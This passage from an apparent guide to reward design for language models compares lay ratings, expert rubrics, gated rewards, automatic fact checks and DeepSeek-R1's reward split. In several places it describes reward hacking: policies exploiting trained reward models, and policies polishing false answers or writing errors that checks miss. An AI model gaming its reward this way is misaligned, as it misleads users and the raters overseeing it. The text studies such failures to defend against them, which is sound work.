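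Zhou and colleagues used this design for planning websites. Their system broke the plan into small multiple-choice questions, which users could also answer with "don't know" or "don't care", instead of asking them to describe everything they wanted. The finished plans met 67% of users' requirements with GPT-5 and 62% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 50% and 57% for plans from an ordinary conversation.

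A language model played the users in most of these tests, and another scored the plans. The task also differs from rating factual answers because users are the authority on what they want from a website.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 420 real lay participants on questions covering specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and the detection of deception. The questions had known answers, so the answer key took the place of the expert. Participants answered questions instead of rating answers, but they also had to decide when to trust a model, in this case GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025.

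On the main test set, GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, while a majority vote of participants was correct on 49.9%. The participants were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so there was little for people to correct. Passing questions to people when the model was unsure raised accuracy by only 0.4 points, a difference the study was far too small to detect reliably.

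They also tested two aids on 122 questions where the model had low confidence. The first showed participants the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%.

Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions that the model had answered correctly. On those it had got wrong, the rise was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. Weighting these by the number of questions in each group reproduces the overall gain:

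0.377 × 17.4 + 0.623 × 5.3 = 9.9

About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from questions where participants only had to accept the model's answer. The other questions matter more for a rater who is supposed to catch the model's mistakes. Participants also tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct, and on tedious questions some used the suggestions as a shortcut instead of checking them.

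If raters agree with an answer key more often when they have an aid, the aid may only have made them trust a model that is usually right. A developer can check for this by reporting the results separately for the model's wrong answers, as Xu and colleagues did.

The second aid split each question into about nine smaller ones on average. GPT-5-mini answered those it was confident about, participants answered the rest, and the model combined the results. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long stories and by 10 points on factual questions that required a web search, but lowered it by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions. Each of these figures is based on a small number of questions.

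Splitting the questions did not help participants detect deception at all. They were supposed to decide whether an AI system was behaving suspiciously in a conversation, but GPT-5-mini split up the topic of the conversation instead of that question. For a conversation about gardening, for instance, the smaller questions were about gardening rather than whether the system was being deceptive.

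## Adding experts and automatic checks

Sources, critiques and debates help lay raters only if the raters can check them. Where they can't, a developer can use an expert or an automatic check to judge whether answers are true. Lay ratings are still useful for rejecting clearly wrong answers and showing which answers people find easy to read. Readability is worth keeping in the reward, because the policy that Wen and colleagues trained on the true reward alone often gave explanations that raters found unconvincing.

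It makes sense to use lay ratings before expert ones because they cost less. In the filtering example, half of the policy's answers about simvastatin and clarithromycin are clearly wrong, so a reward model trained on lay ratings halves the number that a pharmacist has to read. If only 2% of the policy's answers were clearly wrong, the reward model would save the pharmacist almost no reading.

### A weighted sum or a gate

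The simplest way to combine the two signals is a weighted sum:

R = s + w · c

Here s is a style score learned from lay ratings, c is 1 if the expert or the check finds the answer correct and 0 if not, and w is the weight on correctness. The alternative is a gate, which an answer has to pass before its style counts:

R = s if c = 1, and R = −10 if c = 0

The −10 stands for any value below the lowest style score a correct answer could get. Zero would be too high, because style scores can be negative, and a correct but clumsy answer with a negative score would rank below a false one.

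With w = 1 and invented style scores, the two methods give these rewards:

| Answer | Style score | Sum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False "Yes", plain | 0.8 | 0.8 | −10 |
| False "Yes", warm and well laid out | 3.0 | 3.0 | −10 |
| Correct "No", blunt | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Correct "No", warm and well laid out | 2.8 | 3.8 | 2.8 |

The warm "Yes" gives dangerous advice, but its total score is still 0.8 points higher than that of the blunt "No". A correctness weight above 1.8 would reverse the order, but only until the policy learns to write a "Yes" with an even higher style score. A developer can prevent this by squeezing the style score into the range from 0 to 1 and giving correctness a weight above 1, so that every correct answer scores higher than every false one.

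The sum still rewards the policy for making a false answer more appealing. If the policy hasn't learned whether the two medicines interact, it can raise its score by improving its style, which also makes its mistakes harder for raters to spot. The gate gives both versions of the "Yes" the same reward, so the policy gains nothing by polishing it. GopherCite's raters applied a similar gate when only one of two answers was both plausible and supported.

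If all of the policy's answers to a question fail the gate, they get the same reward and the policy learns nothing from them. A gate also depends heavily on the accuracy of its check. Suppose that, of every 100 answers the policy writes, the lay filter removes the clearly wrong ones and leaves 20 correct answers and 30 with hidden errors. If the check accepts 90% of the correct answers and 20% of those with hidden errors, 18 correct answers and 6 wrong ones pass both. This means 75% of the passing answers are correct, compared with 40% for the lay filter alone.

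Training can undo this improvement if the style score favours false answers. If the false answers that pass the check keep the 0.41-point lead that lay raters gave the "Yes", the trained policy gives 67% correct answers at β = 1 but only 5% at β = 0.1, where it mostly writes errors that the check misses. If all passing answers got the same reward, the share of correct answers would stay at 75%. The style score should therefore come from a narrow question, such as which answer is easier to read, and have little influence on the reward.

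### Automatic checks of facts and instructions

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) combines a reward model's score with the scores from two automatic checks in a weighted sum. A language model first selects which checks to run based on the user's request.

The factuality check takes two answers and lists where their claims differ. It writes search queries about only those differences, which takes less work than checking every claim. It then gathers evidence, either from Google or from what the language model already learned, and scores each answer 0 or 1. The other check covers instructions such as a word limit. A language model writes a short Python program to test whether the answer follows each instruction, and the score is the share of tests the answer passes.

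Peng and colleagues added these scores to the score from ArmoRM, an existing reward model, and gave each a weight of 1. A failed fact check lowers an answer's total by one point, which is enough to rank it below an answer that passes only if its ArmoRM score is less than one point higher. They tested the system on the factual benchmarks RM-Bench and JudgeBench, and on a new set of 444 pairs about following instructions.

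| Accuracy | ArmoRM alone | With checks by small open models | With checks by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, normal pairs | 76.7% | 79.3% | 86.0% |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 34.6% | 53.5% | 60.2% |
| JudgeBench, knowledge questions | 51.9% | 52.9% | 68.2% |
| Overall, including instructions | 56.5% | 63.2% | 72.5% |

On the hard pairs, ArmoRM did much worse than guessing, so something other than accuracy must have led it to score the false answers higher. The checks brought the system above 50%. On JudgeBench, the small open models added only one point, which suggests that checking requires a good deal of knowledge about the subject.

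The steps of the factuality check mattered more than having a second model. When GPT-4o mini scored each answer without following the steps, accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 68.2% to 52.9%. Using Google search also lowered accuracy, to 60.7%. Peng and colleagues suspect that the search results contained irrelevant material.

They then used the system to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. The policy wrote eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts and learned to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. Before training, it answered 54.8% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA correctly. Training on ArmoRM's scores alone lowered this to 51.6%, while training with the checks by small open models raised it slightly, to 55.3%, so the checks mainly prevented a loss of accuracy. Both trained versions scored about the same on a general test of conversation (6.0 and 6.1 out of 10).

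A checker can be small if its task is narrow. In Gehrmann's test of whether articles supported their summaries, a model trained for this task had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, while none of the general language models exceeded 0.50. The specialised model had the advantage of training on verdicts from the same dataset.

### How DeepSeek-R1 divides its rewards

A developer can also use different rewards for different kinds of task. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek did this for its reasoning models. DeepSeek trained the first of these, R1-Zero, using only rule-based rewards. A program compared the model's final answers to mathematics problems with the known answers, and a compiler ran its code against test cases. Another rule rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places. DeepSeek used no trained reward model for these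 tasks because it had found that policies exploit such models in large-scale training.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek added a reward that rose with the share of words in the intended language. This made the text more readable but slightly lowered performance. Such a trade-off can happen when rewards are added together, because a gain in one can offset a loss in another.

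R1 also learned from general prompts, where no rule could settle which answer was best. For these, DeepSeek used two reward models. The safety model learned from answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labelled "safe" or "unsafe". The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers, rated by DeepSeek's own model DeepSeek-V3 instead of people. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order. DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear winner and made sure that winners and losers were of similar length across the dataset.

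DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the final 400 of the last training stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them risked reward hacking.

The journal version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), gives results for each stage. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions, and AIME is a mathematics competition.

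| | R1-Zero, rules only | R1 before the last stage | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preference) | 24.7% | 62.1% | 87.6% |
| Arena-Hard (preference) | 53.6% | 75.6% | 92.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| SimpleQA | 30.3% | 24.9% | 30.1% |

R1 did far better than R1-Zero on the preference benchmarks but no better on factual questions, and worse on graduate-level science. The last stage mixed both kinds of reward, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the preference rewards. The gain on Arena-Hard also calls for some caution, because DeepSeek-V3 had judged the training pairs with that benchmark's prompt format.

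This division keeps the preference reward out of mathematics, but it wouldn't help the patient on simvastatin. Although their question has a correct answer, it would probably count as a general prompt, so the reward would depend on which answer a language model ranked higher.

In the more recent *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) make roughly the same distinction. They describe verifiers as effective for mathematics, logic and programming, and say it is unclear how to supervise tasks that lack them. They mention rubrics as one approach and cite the report on Kimi K2, an open Chinese model from 2025, as an example.

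### Rubrics written by specialists

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer. A specialist writes it once, and a language model can then apply it to any number of answers. For the question about simvastatin, a pharmacist might write:

- Tells the patient to stop simvastatin during the course of clarithromycin (5 points)
- Explains that the combination can damage muscle (3 points)
- Tells the patient to finish the antibiotic (2 points)

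The correct "No" gets 8 points, and the false "Yes" gets 2 for its reminder to finish the course. A model can apply the rubric without any knowledge of pharmacology, because it only checks whether the answer contains the advice. But the score is a weighted sum, so a long false answer could score high on a rubric with many minor criteria. The pharmacist can prevent this by requiring an answer to meet the first criterion before it can earn points for the others.

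Gehrmann calls reward models that score rubrics instead of general preferences a popular approach, citing *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). The best-known medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. Clinicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation, and a language model marked each criterion as met or unmet. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues write in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) that the HealthBench team reported that GPT-4.1 matched human experts on all 34 criteria it evaluated.

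Other medical studies report high agreement when the task is clearly defined. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a model sorted answers to patients' questions about surgery into four categories and agreed with physicians 93.1% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.852. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, a model applied an established rubric to clinical summaries. Its scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with those of human evaluators, where 1 is perfect agreement. Each evaluation took 22 seconds.

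Williams and colleagues found much lower agreement when raters used a general rubric. Their study, in *npj Digital Medicine*, used questions from community health workers in Rwanda and answers written by language models and clinicians. Six other clinicians and five language models scored the answers from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria, such as agreement with medical consensus and understanding of the local context. The researchers counted a model as matching the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs.

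The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, matched the clinicians on four of the eleven criteria. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, matched them on three. Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient on eight criteria, and GPT-5 was too harsh on eight. Williams and colleagues also combined the judges into juries and chose weights to bring the scores closer to the clinicians', but the best jury matched them on only five criteria.

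None of the models detected the demographic bias that the clinicians saw in some answers, and nearly all of them gave every answer a perfect score for it. Because they all missed it, a jury could not correct the mistake. The models also agreed with one another more than with the clinicians, with an average kappa of 0.53 compared with 0.22.

Three of the models favoured longer answers much more strongly than the clinicians did. For each standard step in length, the odds of a higher rating rose by a factor of 3.4 with Gemini and 2.6 with Claude, but only 1.2 with the clinicians. A policy trained against these judges would probably learn to write longer answers. Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues found in *Who Judges the Judge?* that models' verdicts on answers to French medical questions also varied with the source of the answer.

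The clinicians are also an imperfect standard, since their average kappa with one another was only 0.32 and they were much more likely to give high ratings to answers by fellow clinicians. Williams and colleagues also used a simple prompt without Rwandan guidelines, and they expect that a better one might narrow the gap. The criteria probably explain much of the difference from HealthBench, because deciding whether an answer names the right dose is easier than rating its agreement with medical consensus from 1 to 5.

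Cost is the main argument for letting a model apply the rubric. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, the panel of senior doctors, each with at least three years of clinical experience, earned about $9.17 per answer evaluated. The most expensive model cost about 12 cents per answer.

### When experts disagree

Experts can't give a clear signal about truth or safety if they use different standards. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 answers by language models to invented messages about mental health. They practised together for 90 minutes, then separately rated eight aspects of each answer on a five-point scale with detailed descriptions.

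The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between answers. Under a common guideline, values below 0.40 are poor. The highest value was 0.295, for active listening. Correctness reached 0.204, and the lowest was 0.087, for how well an answer made the limits of an AI system clear.

Averaging the ratings of more experts makes the result more stable. If one expert's reliability is ρ, the average of k experts has a reliability of

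kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Averaging the ratings of three psychiatrists raises reliability from 0.087 to 0.22. Reaching 0.75, which counts as excellent under the guideline, would take 32 psychiatrists. A stable average is also useful only if the psychiatrists are trying to measure the same thing, and these three were not. When the most lenient psychiatrist gave an answer 4 points for its handling of limits, the strictest gave it 2 points in 96% of cases.

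In interviews, the strictest psychiatrist explained that an answer had to include an explicit statement that it came from an AI and not a professional. The most lenient was satisfied if the answer was not presented as therapy and included a suggestion to seek professional help. An average of 3 points represents neither view. A developer could instead ask separately whether an answer includes the statement about AI and whether it includes the suggestion to seek help. The psychiatrists would probably agree on both, and the developer would then have to decide openly which of them to require.

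The figure of 0.087 somewhat overstates how much the psychiatrists disagreed. The strictest one gave 92% of the answers the same score on this aspect, and such low variation lowers the statistic. Still, the psychiatrists disagreed more on answers about suicide and self-harm than on answers about ADHD.

Psychiatric advice is a particularly difficult test of whether experts agree, because no laboratory result shows which reply was right. Pharmacists probably agree much more closely on whether a patient can take simvastatin with clarithromycin. A developer can check this by having two pharmacists judge some of the same answers.

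### Updating a reward model with written feedback

A reward model can learn more from an expert who explains what is wrong with an answer than from one who only gives it a score. Ye and Benton tested this on two tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for experiments in AI safety research. In both cases a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1 or 4.5, stood in for the human expert and gave detailed written feedback and a score.

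The reward model was another copy of the model that wrote the stories or plans (the policy). After each round of training, the "expert" commented on new answers. Ye and Benton used the comments to update the reward model, either by adding guidance to its prompt or by training it to write similar feedback. They then continued training the policy without resetting it.

They judged each method by what fraction of the possible improvement in the expert's average score it achieved. The maximum is the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 judgements.

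Without any updates to the reward model, training achieved 8% of the possible improvement for the stories and 39% for the research plans. Updating only the prompt achieved at most about 35% in either case, so it didn't help with the plans. Training the reward model on the written feedback achieved the full improvement for the stories with a third of the judgements, or about 80% of it with up to 20 times fewer. For the plans, it achieved the full improvement with a tenth of the judgements.

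The improvement came from the explanations. A reward model trained only on the expert's scores for the stories became unreliable within 200 steps of every update, even when it had as many judgements as the most thorough version. In another test, written feedback worked as well without scores as with them.

Even with these savings, the bill is large. On the story task, the cheapest version began with 3,000 judgements and added 1,500 at each update. At the Rwandan rate of $9.17 each, the first 3,000 would cost about $27,500, and written feedback takes longer to give than a set of ratings. Human experts are also likely to disagree with each other more than a single language model disagrees with itself. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and neither task tested whether the reward model learned facts. A comment about clarithromycin may improve the reward model's scores for that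 medicine without teaching it which other antibiotics interact with simvastatin.

### Spending a small expert budget

A developer who can afford only a few days of an expert's time should spend it where it prevents the most harm per minute. For each kind of question, this is roughly

n · e · h / t

Here n is how often users ask the question, e is the share of answers that are false but pass the lay filter and the automatic checks, h is the harm from one such answer, and t is the number of minutes the expert needs to write a rubric.

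| Kind of question (invented figures) | Times asked (n) | Passing answers that are false (e) | Harm (h) | Minutes (t) | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simvastatin with clarithromycin | 1,000 | 60% | 5 | 20 | 150 |
| How long a cold lasts | 10,000 | 2% | 1 | 10 | 20 |

The pharmacist should start with the question about simvastatin, even though the one about colds is ten times as common. Writing a rubric is also a better use of their time than judging answers one by one. At the prices in the Rwandan study, clinicians would charge about $9,200 to judge 1,000 answers, while having a model apply a rubric to the same answers would cost about $120.

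The developer doesn't know the error rate e at the start, so the expert should first check a small random sample of passing answers to each kind of question. Twenty answers per kind are enough to tell an error rate of 60% from one of 2%. The expert can start with the kinds that raters most often marked "cannot judge".

Carefully choosing which individual answers get feedback may matter less. Ye and Benton tried giving feedback on the answers where the reward model's scores varied most, or where it disagreed most with the expert, and neither method worked better than choosing at random. They tested this only for updates to the prompt, and only on tasks where the expert was judging quality rather than looking for rare, dangerous mistakes.

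Some of the expert's time has to go to testing. When Ye and Benton updated only the prompt, they used most of the expert's judgements to compare versions of the reward model and to notice when the policy was getting worse. A developer who uses all of the expert's time on rubrics can't tell whether they worked. It is therefore safer to set aside the test questions, and have a second expert judge some of them, before anyone writes a rubric.
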